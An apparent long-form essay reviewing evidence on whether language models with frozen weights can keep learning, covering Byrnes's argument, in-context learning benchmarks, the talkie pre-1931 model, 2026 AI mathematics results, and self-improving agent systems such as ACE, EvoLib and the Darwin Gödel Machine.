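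Context differs from training because the stored weights never change and the effect disappears along with the context. The patch also differs for each token, so no single updated network could replace the context exactly. For example, if attention gives (1, −1) for some other token, the ΔW above turns it into (0, 0) and has no effect on it, however relevant the context might be. Dherin and colleagues approximated such a network by fitting a fixed patch to as many as 100 queries at once. The more queries they used, the better the patch worked on new ones, but they tried this only on a one-layer model that fitted straight lines.

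The formula also holds for a network with random weights or a nonsensical prompt, so it can't show that a model has learned anything useful. Dherin and colleagues also describe the successive patches as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any series of additions can be written that way. Their experiments are better evidence of learning. On the line-fitting tasks, the patches pointed in nearly the same direction as the weight changes from real training on the same examples, and the error fell in a similar way.

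Dherin and colleagues summarise an older dispute about whether examples in the context teach a model something new or only trigger a skill it already has. Min and colleagues found in 2022 that replacing the labels in the examples with random ones reduced performance only slightly, which suggests that the examples trigger existing skills. Wei and colleagues later found that larger models do learn from switched labels. Both effects probably occur, and large models seem to learn more from the examples than small ones do.

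### How much a context can store

Patel's figure of about 320 kilobytes of KV cache per token follows from the dimensions of Llama 3 70B. The model has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads, and each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, one token takes up

80 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

or about 0.33 MB. A million tokens would take about 330 GB. The model's 70 billion weights take 140 GB at the same precision, so the cache overtakes them at around 430,000 tokens. Raw storage is therefore not what limits learning from context.

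The 330 GB cache contains much less new information than its size suggests, though, because the text and the weights together determine everything in it. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16 bits, so a million tokens contain at most about 2 MB of new information. The rest of the cache consists of intermediate results, stored so that the network doesn't have to recompute them.

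External memory takes very little storage because a system can save the text and rebuild the cache when needed. A one-terabyte disk would hold about 500 billion tokens, half a million times as many as a million-token window, so the difficulty is finding the right passage and using it properly.

### How well models use unfamiliar material

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models learn from their context by putting everything they needed for each task there. Experts wrote 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks based on them. The contexts contained material that models were unlikely to have seen in training, such as the laws of an invented country or a new programming language. Without the context, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With it, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

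These scores look worse than they are because a model solved a task only if it met every criterion, and tasks had 16.6 criteria on average. If the criteria were independent, a model that met 92% of them would solve only a quarter of the tasks. GPT-5.1 solved over 40% of the tasks that involved applying legal rules and regulations, but models were clearly weaker at working out a pattern from data or reasoning about a simulated environment, where they averaged about 12%. This weakness matters for self-improvement because a system that learns from its own experience has to find the rules for itself.

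More than half of the failed answers ignored part of the context, and at least 60% misapplied part of it. Better models ignored less of the context but misapplied it about as often as weaker ones. More reasoning helped only slightly, raising GPT-5.1's score from 21.2% to 23.7%. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the task or the context, confirming that the information was there. Twelve methods for managing context gave only limited gains over showing models the whole text.

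In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap inside the networks. When a context gave familiar material a new meaning, open models could represent that meaning internally and still fail to use it for a task. Leading closed reasoning models were also unreliable at such tasks. Everyday material is no easier. The best of ten models solved 19.3% of the tasks in *CL-bench Life* (2026), which uses material such as messy group chats.

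The CL-bench scores come from late-2025 models that newer ones have since replaced. All the tests above give the model ready-made material to learn from, while other tests measure what it learns by doing. On Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, which Asawa presented, the largest average gain from experience was 0.241, roughly a quarter of the distance from a system's score without memory to a reference ceiling. Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved this both with plain in-context learning and inside Claude Code. A memory add-on called Mem0 gave GPT-5.4 a larger gain than plain context did (0.224 against 0.189) but a lower final score, which can happen when a system starts from a lower score.

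*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, followed five models for 12 hours as they worked on 134 tasks and learned from the results. Their average performance S after t hours closely followed the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time needed to reach half of it, and β sets how steep the curve is. For Claude Opus 4.8, the ceiling was 0.55, t_mid was 0.8 hours and β was 0.93. These values put its score at about 0.51 after 12 hours and 0.53 after 24, so the second 12 hours would add only about 0.02. The close fit is good evidence that learning slows within 12 hours, but weaker evidence that it would eventually stop, because every curve of this form has a ceiling.

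The most recent results are more encouraging. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, models play an obscure board game ten times while keeping notes, and their score is the number of objectives, out of a possible 21, that they complete in the better of the last two games. The benchmark measures learning by comparing this score with that of a model that plays only two games. In July 2026 the difference was close to zero or negative, and an outside audit found that the models' notes contained uncorrected contradictions and many irrelevant anecdotes. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was gaining five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models were gaining two or three.

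Final scores have risen too. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI reported average scores above the median human player's and occasional scores that matched the best human's. Astra had found a way to use one card to avoid much of the game's difficulty, as had the top human player. The researchers then banned the card, and Astra's published score comes from games without it. These scores also reflect skill that a model had before its first game. Epoch AI also tried giving models 18 games instead of 10, which made little difference. It ended those longer runs in September, before it reported the gain for Opus 5.5, so they may be weak evidence about a model that does learn from practice.

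## The argument that new concepts need new weights

Epoch AI's board game was obscure, but its rules use concepts that appear in every language model's training data, such as cards, turns and objectives. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, argued in March 2026 that a model with fixed weights could not learn a whole field of ideas that was missing from its training data. If he is right, such a model could collect notes and tools for years and still only combine the concepts it learned in training.

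### Byrnes's premises

Byrnes starts from programs that clearly keep learning, such as the deep Q network, which learned Atari games in 2013, and AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Both have a procedure for choosing the next move and a rule for permanently changing their weights afterwards. They can start from random weights and become very good without an expert to copy. He thinks the human brain belongs in the same group.

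His argument about language models comes down to four premises:

1. Real learning builds concepts on concepts. The learner uses each new idea to form the next, over a long series of steps.
2. A forward pass has a fixed number of steps that can depend on one another, so it cannot contain such a series.
3. The weights do not change between passes, so a new idea never joins the ones the model starts from.
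4. Text in the context cannot make up for this, because a model uses a concept fluently only if it used that concept many times in training.

It follows that a field far from the training data would stay unintelligible to the model no matter how many notes it had. The argument depends mostly on premise 4, because without it a model could write an idea down in one pass and build on it in the next.

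In linear algebra, for example, concepts build on other concepts. A matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one list of numbers, called a vector, into another. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only rescales, so that Av = λv for some number λ. Principal component analysis, a common way of simplifying data, uses the eigenvectors of a matrix that records how measurements vary together. Someone who knows the subject treats "eigenvector" as a single idea, while a beginner has to work through its definition every time. If each definition used three terms from the level below, a term five levels up would expand into 3⁵ = 243 basic terms.

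Unpacking also uses up layers. Suppose a network needs four layers to work out each level from the one below. With 80 layers, like Llama 3 70B, it could work out at most 20 levels in one forward pass, and a longer context wouldn't raise that limit. Training could store the finished concept in the weights, which would free those layers for other computation.

Byrnes mainly argues against the idea that a model could gain the ability to learn by imitating a learner. Suppose a transformer is trained to predict the moves of a deep Q network as that network improves at the Atari game Breakout. The developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play another ten million moves. Byrnes expects it to play about as well as the deep Q network had, but not to keep improving as that network would. An ideal imitator that could search every possible program would eventually find the deep Q algorithm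 and run it. But training a transformer searches only the computations that its forward pass can perform, and Byrnes doubts that these include running a different learning algorithm for millions of steps. Likewise, he thinks a language model can imitate a person before or after a month of studying category theory, but not the learning that happens during that month.

He says he is not arguing that language models are stupid, or that they can't lead to superintelligence. His argument also doesn't cover a system in which ordinary code collects data and updates a model's weights in a loop. He would count that as real continual learning, although he separately doubts that such a closed loop would work. He expects somebody to invent a real continual-learning method eventually.

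### Linear algebra, GPT-2 and a sealed data centre

Three thought experiments support the argument. In one, a company removes all linear algebra from a model's training data and then puts linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes expects the model to be unable to work with them properly. This is the most useful of the three because somebody could run it. However, training a leading model just for this would be expensive, and linear algebra would be hard to remove because it appears in so much of physics, statistics and computing.

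The second concerns GPT-2, a weak OpenAI model from 2019. Byrnes says that no context window could turn it into GPT-5. This is surely right in practice. The universality results suggest that even a poor model with enough memory could run a better one step by step, but somebody would have to put the better model into the memory as a program. The example doesn't show how capable a model must be to gain new abilities from its context. Many physics students can teach themselves quantum mechanics from a graduate textbook, though a ten-year-old can't. Similarly, a model with much better weights might be able to use a context that would be wasted on GPT-2.

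In the third, a data centre full of AI systems runs for the equivalent of a century with no contact with the outside world. Byrnes thinks human geniuses in that position, given a virtual world to live in, would develop new sciences and schools of philosophy. He thinks language models with fixed weights would not, however long their contexts. Here he disagrees with Amodei, who has suggested that context might be enough. One commenter objected that people need data too, since babies sealed in a room would never learn to speak. People do need data, but Byrnes's geniuses enter as educated adults, and the models enter already trained. The bigger problem is that nobody has run anything like this, so the thought experiment mostly shows what Byrnes expects.

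### Writing as a way around fixed depth

Premise 2, about the fixed number of steps, is the easiest to make precise. A commenter who broadly agreed with Byrnes said that a transformer with D layers can carry out at most on the order of D steps of gradient descent in a forward pass, however long its context is. The commenter attributed this limit to the transformer design rather than to imitation learning, and thought that a network with the right kind of recurrent state might avoid it.

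Complexity theory supports the limit. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), fixed-depth transformers cannot recognise all regular languages if standard conjectures hold. Recognising these languages includes simple kinds of tracking, such as following five cups through any number of swaps. A fixed-depth transformer will therefore fail once there are enough swaps, although each one is trivial.

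But each token a language model writes goes back in at the first layer, so the next pass can continue from the last layer's result. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (Huang, Wang and Lee, 2025) proves that this helps a simple one-layer network solve line-fitting problems. The network could take only one step of gradient descent when it had to answer at once, but it learned to take several when it could write intermediate results.

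Take the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) again, and fit y = ωx with a smaller step size of 1/28. Each step is

ω ← ω + (28 − 14ω)/28

Starting from 0, the successive values are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. A network limited to one step would stop at 1 and predict 4 as the partner of 4. If it writes down 1 and reads it back, the next pass can reach 1.5. After four passes the prediction is 7.5, close to the true answer of 8.

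Byrnes anticipated this reply and says that his argument stays the same if one replaces a forward pass with 10,000 forward passes of written reasoning. This seems wrong as a claim about the number of steps. An 80-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens runs through 800,000 layers in sequence, and one that writes a million tokens runs through 80 million, which is plenty for a long series of dependent steps.

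A better defence is that each token a model writes carries very little information, only about 16 bits. This is enough for ω, which is one number, but writing out a new set of 70 billion weights at 16 bits each would take about 70 billion tokens, or some 22 years at 100 tokens a second. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* also found that adding depth is more efficient than adding written steps. But a student can learn linear algebra without a copy of every connection in a mathematician's brain. A textbook of half a million tokens is normally enough, so the dispute is again about what a model can do with a textbook.

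### The stored context as a substitute for weights

Another reply is that the weights do stay fixed, but this matters little because the KV cache changes with every token and can affect the network in the same way as a change in weights. Dherin and colleagues' formula gives an exact equivalence for a single token, and *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to the design of Google's Gemma models. If a long context acts like a large weight update, premise 3 could be true of the stored weights but have no practical importance.

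One commenter imagined an architecture built for this, with a hidden state as large as a trained network's weights that would be updated as the model processed text. Byrnes agreed that a billion numbers in the state could in principle serve as another network's billion weights, and that each update of the state could reproduce a training step. But he strongly believes this would never happen in any useful way. He thinks that training would not find the right update rule, and that running the rule would take many orders of magnitude more computation than running the learning algorithm directly.

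This concession is important because it turns an argument about what is possible into one about what is practical. Another commenter asked Byrnes whether the limit was practical or fundamental. Byrnes replied that his position holds even if all ten million moves fit in the context, and that he wasn't sure what he could add to his original argument. The commenter then pointed out that Byrnes accepts that in-context learning can imitate a few steps of weight updating, but hadn't explained how tight the limit is. Without a number, it is hard to say whether the limit is a little beyond today's models or far beyond them.

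Ordinary transformers have a disadvantage here. When a student reads chapter 10 of a textbook, their understanding of chapter 1 changes. A model reading chapter 10 can consult its stored results for chapter 1 but can't revise them using what it has since learned. It can get some of this benefit by rereading chapter 1, which uses more context. How the text arrives may also matter. The commenter who asked about the limit had noticed that Claude seemed to learn material as well as a person when it read long passages in order, but behaved as if it hadn't read the same documents when it could only search them.

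Another way to avoid premise 3 is to count a whole succession of models as the learner. ChatGPT as a product has learned a great deal from its users' reactions over the years, because OpenAI used them to train later versions. Byrnes's argument doesn't apply to such a system, since its weights do change, but OpenAI's staff make those changes.

### The dispute over algorithm distillation

Some researchers say they have already trained networks to learn with frozen weights, by first training them to imitate learners. The best-known example is algorithm distillation, which Laskin and colleagues published in 2022. They recorded reinforcement-learning agents as they progressed from poor first attempts to success, and trained a transformer to predict each next action from the history so far. With its weights frozen, the transformer then improved over repeated attempts at new tasks, so it seemed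 to have picked up the agents' way of learning.

Byrnes thinks this field confuses learning how to learn with learning how to do the task. He compares it to watching a friend spend an hour and 20 attempts working out a video-game boss's weak point, then beating the boss yourself on the second try. You would have learned faster only because you had seen the answer. He wants researchers to cut off the training recordings well before the teacher reaches its best performance, then check whether the student keeps improving past anything it has seen. He suspects that they would have advertised such a result if they had one.

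A commenter called glazgogabgolab offered the study *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* as a possible counterexample, pointing to a graph in which the student did far better than its teacher. Byrnes replied that the graph covered only the teacher's first 31 episodes, when it was hardly better than chance, and that the student had probably trained on later and better ones. The commenter agreed that they had misread the graph. Byrnes's objection was right, but it showed only that this graph was not evidence either way.

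Two other examples fared better. OmniRL, which glazgogabgolab also cited, trained on large numbers of randomly generated tasks and then adapted to quite different ones, but did not beat good agents trained on those tasks in the usual way. Another commenter trained a small recurrent network to imitate a standard rule for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Its training examples lasted 50 rounds, and it kept learning up to round 100. So imitation can pass on a learning rule, at least when the learner only needs to keep a count and an average for each machine. That task doesn't involve using one new concept to form another, which is what premise 1 is about.

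Byrnes also said in the spring of 2026 that reinforcement learning inside a context had never been demonstrated in the sense that matters, where a model works out complicated new things that nobody has shown it. The October results on Epoch AI's board game are some evidence against him, because Claude Opus 5.5 improved by practising with its own notes and had no expert to copy.

### Whether notes can carry an unfamiliar concept

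This leaves premise 4, that text can't take the place of weights. Byrnes defends it by imagining Grog, a man from 30,000 BC who is given a database with the knowledge of a thousand textbooks and told to design a cheaper laser rangefinder. Grog looks up a laser safety rule but doesn't know what a laser, a pulse or a nanosecond is. He would need years of study before he could use the database, and those years would change his brain. Byrnes thinks language models seem to manage without such study only because they have already trained on nearly everything people have written. He thinks they would have the same trouble as Grog with a science from the year 2100.

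The commenter who prompted this story answered that textbooks are rarely lists of facts. They explain how ideas connect, in an order designed for someone who doesn't know them yet. This is a fair reply to the point about the database, but not to the point about study, because a person still changes while reading a well-organised textbook. A model's only equivalent is its growing context, and CL-bench showed that late-2025 models were bad at using new material. Lepori and colleagues' finding is even closer to what Byrnes predicts, because their models could represent a new meaning internally and still fail to use it.

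Contrary to Byrnes, *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most purposes once models become good at writing notes. This skill is hard because a model has to know which of its ideas came from its context and which from its weights, and then guess how a fresh copy will interpret a few lines about them. Models may simply lack practice. The paper proposes training them with reinforcement learning, which could reward a model when its notes help a later copy succeed. A commenter on Byrnes's argument similarly suggested that as training tasks get longer, models come under more pressure to learn things partway through an attempt.

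Byrnes rejects reinforcement learning as a solution for the same reason he rejects imitation. He says the only practical way to find out what a learning algorithm will do after millions of steps is to run those steps. He adds that searching for new learning algorithms takes an enormous amount of compute, and that even ambitious searches have covered only about 100 bits' worth of possibilities, far less than the code for a learning algorithm contains.

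I don't think this answer reaches the proposal about notes.

A model that writes good explanations only has to leave the next copy better able to use an idea, and that copy can then do the same. It doesn't have to reproduce the millions of steps of another learning algorithm. Ordinary training also produced in-context learning without anyone searching for it by hand. But the training loop in *Prosaic Continual Learning* is an untested sketch, and it doesn't show how many new concepts could be added this way before a model with fixed weights could no longer follow them.

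### A model from 1930 learns some Python

The closest thing to the linear algebra experiment is talkie, a model with 13 billion weights that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Digital computers did not exist then, so programming should be entirely new to it. For comparison, the project's Hugging Face account, talkie-lm, provides a second model with the same architecture, trained on the modern web with the same amount of computation.

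The researchers gave several such pairs of models, of different sizes, a few Python functions as examples and then tested them on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. A model got credit for a problem if at least one of 100 attempts was right. Levine and colleagues published the scores as a chart without exact figures, on a scale that stops at 25%. The models trained on old text did much worse than their counterparts, but improved slowly and steadily with more training computation.

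All their correct programs were either simple one-liners, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to an example. In the most impressive case, the model saw a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write the function that decoded it. It copied the code and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this to suggest some understanding of inverse functions. It may, but the model was allowed 100 attempts, and a model with a 2% chance of making the right change on each attempt would succeed at least once about 87% of the time.

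Keeping modern text out also proved difficult. An earlier version with 7 billion weights had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the 13-billion version has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Old documents can have modern introductions or wrong dates, and the filter missed some of them. Text about Roosevelt wouldn't teach a model Python, but the researchers can't be sure that nothing about computing got through. The chat version is even less suitable for such tests because Claude models helped train it.

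Some of talkie's disadvantage against its twin comes from the many transcription errors in scanned books, not from missing concepts. In controlled tests, a model trained on conventionally scanned text achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

The result is weak evidence for either side. Short programs rely on arithmetic, letters and step-by-step instructions, all of which were familiar in 1930, so a model can succeed without building one new idea on another. A test of learning a whole field would be closer to giving the model a computing textbook and asking it to design a compiler, which translates a programming language into instructions for a machine. Failure would also be weak evidence, since talkie is tiny by current standards and even its twin did poorly. The researchers were planning a model at the level of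 GPT-3, and estimated that they could collect enough old text for one at the level of the original ChatGPT. A steeper rise in scores with model size would be evidence against Byrnes's view, especially if the programs also became longer and less like the examples.

### New mathematics in autumn 2026

Byrnes cited mathematicians who had seen AI solve problems but had not seen it produce new conceptual frames. That evidence soon became outdated. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in the theory of computation. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reported that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

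In a unique game, each variable takes one of k values, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. The unique games conjecture concerns games in which either nearly all the constraints can hold at once or hardly any can. It states that, for a large enough k, telling these two cases apart is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Researchers normally prove such a statement with a reduction, a procedure that turns any instance of a known hard problem into a game of the required kind. A completely new reduction is a major idea, but the hard problems, the games and the notion of a reduction were all in the literature that the model trained on.

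Other results from that autumn support the same conclusion. Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song credited AI with all the main ideas in their fast algorithm for minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points in a network with the smallest total edge weight. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis involved more human direction. Levent Alpöge guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory rests partly on earlier human work, which *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026) said the company had not properly credited.

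These results refute the claim that language models can't have important new ideas, but Byrnes's claim is narrower. He accepts that a model may invent something new out of concepts it already has, but he would not call that learning. He made a similar distinction when a commenter pointed out that models now do programming tasks that take a person eight hours, including time to learn an unfamiliar codebase. Byrnes replied that someone who had read two billion lines of code, which would take about a century of reading day and night, could do those tasks without learning anything new.

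Critics can use this defence against almost any success. Every new idea, including those of Newton and Einstein, uses some older ones, so a critic can always call a discovery a recombination after the fact. The claim is a real prediction only if people agree on a measure beforehand. One candidate is the longest chain of new definitions in a piece of work, each depending on the one before. Such chains are easy to trace in proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. A proof's length alone would be a bad measure, because the first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis had 17 million lines and a version five days later had 76,000.

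It also matters whether the weights stayed fixed during the work. If a company trained its model on partial results along the way, the proof would be an example of the weight-based learning that Byrnes already accepts. Even a proof from a frozen model would mostly test whether the model can invent one layer of new ideas, while premise 4 is about what happens when a model has to use many such layers that exist only in its context. Researchers could use the new proofs to test this. A model that finished training before October 2026 has never seen the construction behind the Unique Games proof, so they could put the proof in its context, ask it to prove something further with the same construction, and compare it with a copy trained on the proof.

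## Agents that rewrite their own notes, tools and code

Several research groups have built small versions of the system that Byrnes doubts, in which notes and tools build up around a model with fixed weights. These systems rewrite their own instructions, save useful code or edit the program that runs them. Their test scores usually rise, sometimes steeply, but it is harder to tell what kind of improvement the scores reflect and whether it would continue.

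### The loop these systems share

Nearly all of them repeat five steps:

1. The agent attempts a task with the notes and tools it has.
2. A test suite, an answer key or a model judges the result.
3. A model reads the record of the attempt and writes a change, such as a new note.
4. A rule decides whether to keep the change.
5. Later attempts use whatever was kept.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, put this into one equation. Let sₜ be everything the system stores outside the weights, Δₜ the proposed change, and cₜ a decision that is 1 for "keep" and 0 for "drop". Then

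sₜ₊₁ = sₜ ⊕ cₜΔₜ

where ⊕ means applying the edit. The imaginary billing agent's rule about running the test suite was a change of this kind, but nobody checked that it helped before keeping it, so c was always 1. The systems below differ mainly in what s contains and how they choose c. People designed the loop in every case, so none of the changes is spontaneous self-modification.

### Notes and prompts

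Notes are easier for an agent to change than tools or code. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ACE in which one frozen model, DeepSeek-V3.1, plays three roles. The Generator attempts a task, the Reflector draws lessons from the record of the attempt, and the Curator turns those lessons into short entries for a "playbook" that the model reads in later attempts. Each entry has an identifier and two counters for how often it helped and how often it misled. Ordinary code then adds the new entries and removes near-duplicates, so the model never rewrites the whole playbook.

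Dynamic Cheatsheet, a system that preceded ACE, rewrote all its notes after every task. In one run its notes had grown to 18,282 tokens by step 60, and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed them to 122 tokens and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it got with no notes. Zhang and colleagues, who developed ACE, call this context collapse. Notes can also lose detail gradually, as repeated rewriting removes the conditions under which a lesson applies. For example, "Amounts in the billing database are in cents" might become "amounts are in cents", which is wrong outside that database.

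The run used AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday chores in simulated apps, such as splitting a bill with roommates. After ACE went through 90 training tasks up to five times, its average score on new tasks rose from 42.4% to 59.4%. It still reached 57.2% when the Reflector didn't have the correct answers and relied on signs such as whether the code ran. On the easier half of the benchmark, ACE gained 17.0 points when it added entries one at a time and only 3.6 when it didn't.

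The gains levelled off quickly. With one round of reflection per attempt, ACE scored 61.3% on that easier half. Three rounds gave 65.8%, five gave 67.6%, and ten gave 65.2%.

The gains also depended on good feedback. On FiNER, a test of labelling figures in financial reports, ACE raised accuracy from 70.7% to 78.3% when it had the correct answers during practice. When it had to learn during the test without them, accuracy fell to 67.3%. ACE can tolerate some bad advice, though. When the researchers had the Reflector give deliberately harmful lessons at every fifth step, accuracy was still 76.1%, and it fell below the starting level only when the lessons were harmful at every step.

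ACE also worked with other models and subjects. GPT-5.1's score rose from 54.2% to 65.8% on the easier AppWorld tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.1's rose from 75.2% to 90.2% on medical diagnosis after 1,000 training examples. But ACE wrote a new playbook each time, from examples of the same kind as the test. The results therefore don't show that notes from one subject help with another, which a general capability would require.

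GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) evolves a whole prompt instead of a growing list. It runs a prompt on a few tasks, shows a model what went wrong, and asks for a better version. It keeps any prompt that is the best so far on at least one task, unless another prompt makes it redundant. Suppose prompt A is best on tasks 1 and 2, and prompt B only on task 3. A search that ranked prompts by average score would discard B. GEPA keeps both, and chooses A as the starting point for the next revision twice as often as B. Across six tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, it scored 6% higher on average than a reinforcement-learning method that updates weights, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. On AppWorld it raised DeepSeek-V3.1's score only from 42.4% to 46.4%, a much smaller gain than ACE's, perhaps because a compact prompt leaves out too many details about the apps.

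### Libraries of skills

A system can also save solutions and reuse them as parts of new ones. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the video game Minecraft, saved the programs it wrote and called them in later tasks. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) points out that Voyager never rewrote the mechanism it used to improve.

EvoLib, from Microsoft Research, applies the idea to mathematics, programming and planning (Xu, Sordoni and colleagues, 2026, *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library*). Its library holds skills, which are functions, solved sub-problems or workflows that the model can adapt, and insights, which are written lessons such as a reminder to scale the features before using logistic regression. For each new problem, the system draws some relevant entries, makes several attempts, judges them itself and extracts new entries from the best one. If a new entry is close to an old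 one, the model merges them into something more general.

A library like this soon fills up with entries of doubtful value, so EvoLib gives each one a weight that determines how often the system draws it. The main part of the weight is

F = log(average score with the entry) − log(average score without it)

If attempts that used an entry averaged 0.6 and those that didn't averaged 0.4, F is log 1.5, or about 0.41. EvoLib averages F over all the problems on which it tried the entry, so one lucky success has little effect, and EvoLib gradually stops using old entries when a more general one serves the same purpose better. Skills get extra credit if the attempt that produced them went well.

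On three benchmarks the system went through the problems repeatedly, without seeing any correct answers. Xu and colleagues compared it with a simpler method that spends the same computation on separate attempts at each problem and picks the one that looks best:

| Benchmark and model | One attempt | Best of many attempts | EvoLib |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, competition mathematics (o4-mini) | 57.0% | 74.2% | 77.4% |
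| BigCodeBench Hard (GPT-4o) | 29.7% | 37.2% | 40.8% |
| LiveCodeBench Hard (o4-mini) | 58.8% | 67.5% | 70.0% |

EvoLib gained 20 points in mathematics, but simply trying again gives 17 of them. On LiveCodeBench, a method that combines several attempts into a better one, without a shared library, matched EvoLib's 70.0%. The library itself seems to add between zero and four points.

The results on PDDL, a set of planning puzzles, are better evidence of learning because the system attempted each puzzle only once. The system's success rate rose from 62.8% to 72.8%, so experience with earlier puzzles must have helped with later ones. The model could also judge its own work almost perfectly on these puzzles, which it could not do on the coding benchmarks. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, the gain was only about four points.

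Xu and colleagues found that one library for all the problems in BigCodeBench worked better than a separate one for each problem, especially with more computation. The entries therefore carry over between problems, at least within a benchmark. Scores kept rising across the amounts of computation they tried, though the gains slowed as the library grew if entries weren't merged or weighted. The problem sets were fixed, with 148 problems in BigCodeBench Hard and 80 in LiveCodeBench Hard, which is too few to show whether a library would keep helping for years.

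### An agent that edits its own program

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) edits its own scaffold. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. In practice nobody can prove that a coding agent will do better with, say, a new search tool. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; not the Zhang and Hu who developed ACE) therefore tests rewrites by experiment instead of requiring a proof.

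The system starts with one simple agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. In each iteration, the system picks an agent from its archive to be the parent. The parent looks at logs of its own performance, proposes a feature and edits its own code to add it. The system tests the edited version, called the child, on coding tasks. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

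The chance of becoming a parent rises with an agent's score and falls with the number of working children it already has. In simplified form,

chance ∝ score / (1 + number of children)

An agent that scores 40% and has seven children gets a weight of 0.40/8 = 0.05. One that scores 30% and has one child gets 0.30/2 = 0.15, so the system is three times as likely to pick the lower-scoring agent, though every agent keeps some chance of being picked.

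After 80 iterations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, which consists of real bugs and feature requests in Python projects, up from 20.0% for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, o3-mini attempted the exercises and Claude wrote the changes to the agent. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on a sample of 50 exercises, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The useful changes included a tool that edits individual lines, a step that makes several attempts and has a model choose among them, and a record of earlier attempts.

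Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment again with parts of the system removed. In one version the original agent wrote all the changes, so improvements in coding could not make later changes better. Scores rose at first but soon tapered off. The other version had no archive, and each agent built on the latest working one, so one bad change made all later progress harder. The full DGM beat both. Its best agent descended from two agents that had scored worse than their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. One Avida population likewise reached its hardest function through a harmful mutation.

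The DGM was still improving late in the run, and its developers leave open how much more it would improve in a longer one. A single SWE-bench run takes about two weeks and is expensive. The developers acknowledge that the frozen model limits what the system can do. The agents also could not change the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive.

Later systems relax that second restriction or choose parents differently. Hyperagents (2026) lets the system edit its own self-modification procedure. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that this brought gains across several domains and calls such systems "fully open-ended". Tierra also looked open-ended until people ran it for longer. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants instead of its own score. This method could favour an agent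 that scores 30% but whose children score 45% over one that scores 40% but whose children do no better. The same survey covers Live-SWE-Agent, which builds tools for itself while working on a task.

### Whether more effort keeps paying off

Lin, Lu and colleagues make the boldest claim about where this could lead. They propose that computation spent on improving a deployed system is a third way to scale AI, alongside computation spent on training and on answering. Let P\*(C) be the best average performance that any improvement method could reach with a budget of C. Their evolution-scaling hypothesis is that

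if C₁ < C₂, then P\*(C₁) < P\*(C₂)

By definition, P\* can never fall as the budget grows, because a method with a larger budget can do whatever a method with a smaller one does and leave the rest unused. The substantive part of the hypothesis is that P\* always rises. Even if it does, the increases could keep shrinking, as they can under the novelty condition for open-endedness. P\* could then stay below a ceiling, so the hypothesis doesn't support unlimited improvement even if it is correct.

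The evidence comes from a system called A-Evolve. One model, the solver, attempts tasks, while another, the evolver, works out why the solver failed, plans a fix, writes it and tests it before keeping it. The researchers tested five solvers on 50 new AppWorld tasks after practice on 50 others, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the evolver. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 32% to 64%, Gemini 3 Flash from 56% to 82%, and GPT-5 from 80% to 88%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 86% to 90%, a difference of only two tasks. Of the parts the researchers tried removing from the system, losing the final test hurt performance most, because faulty tools then built up in the stored state.

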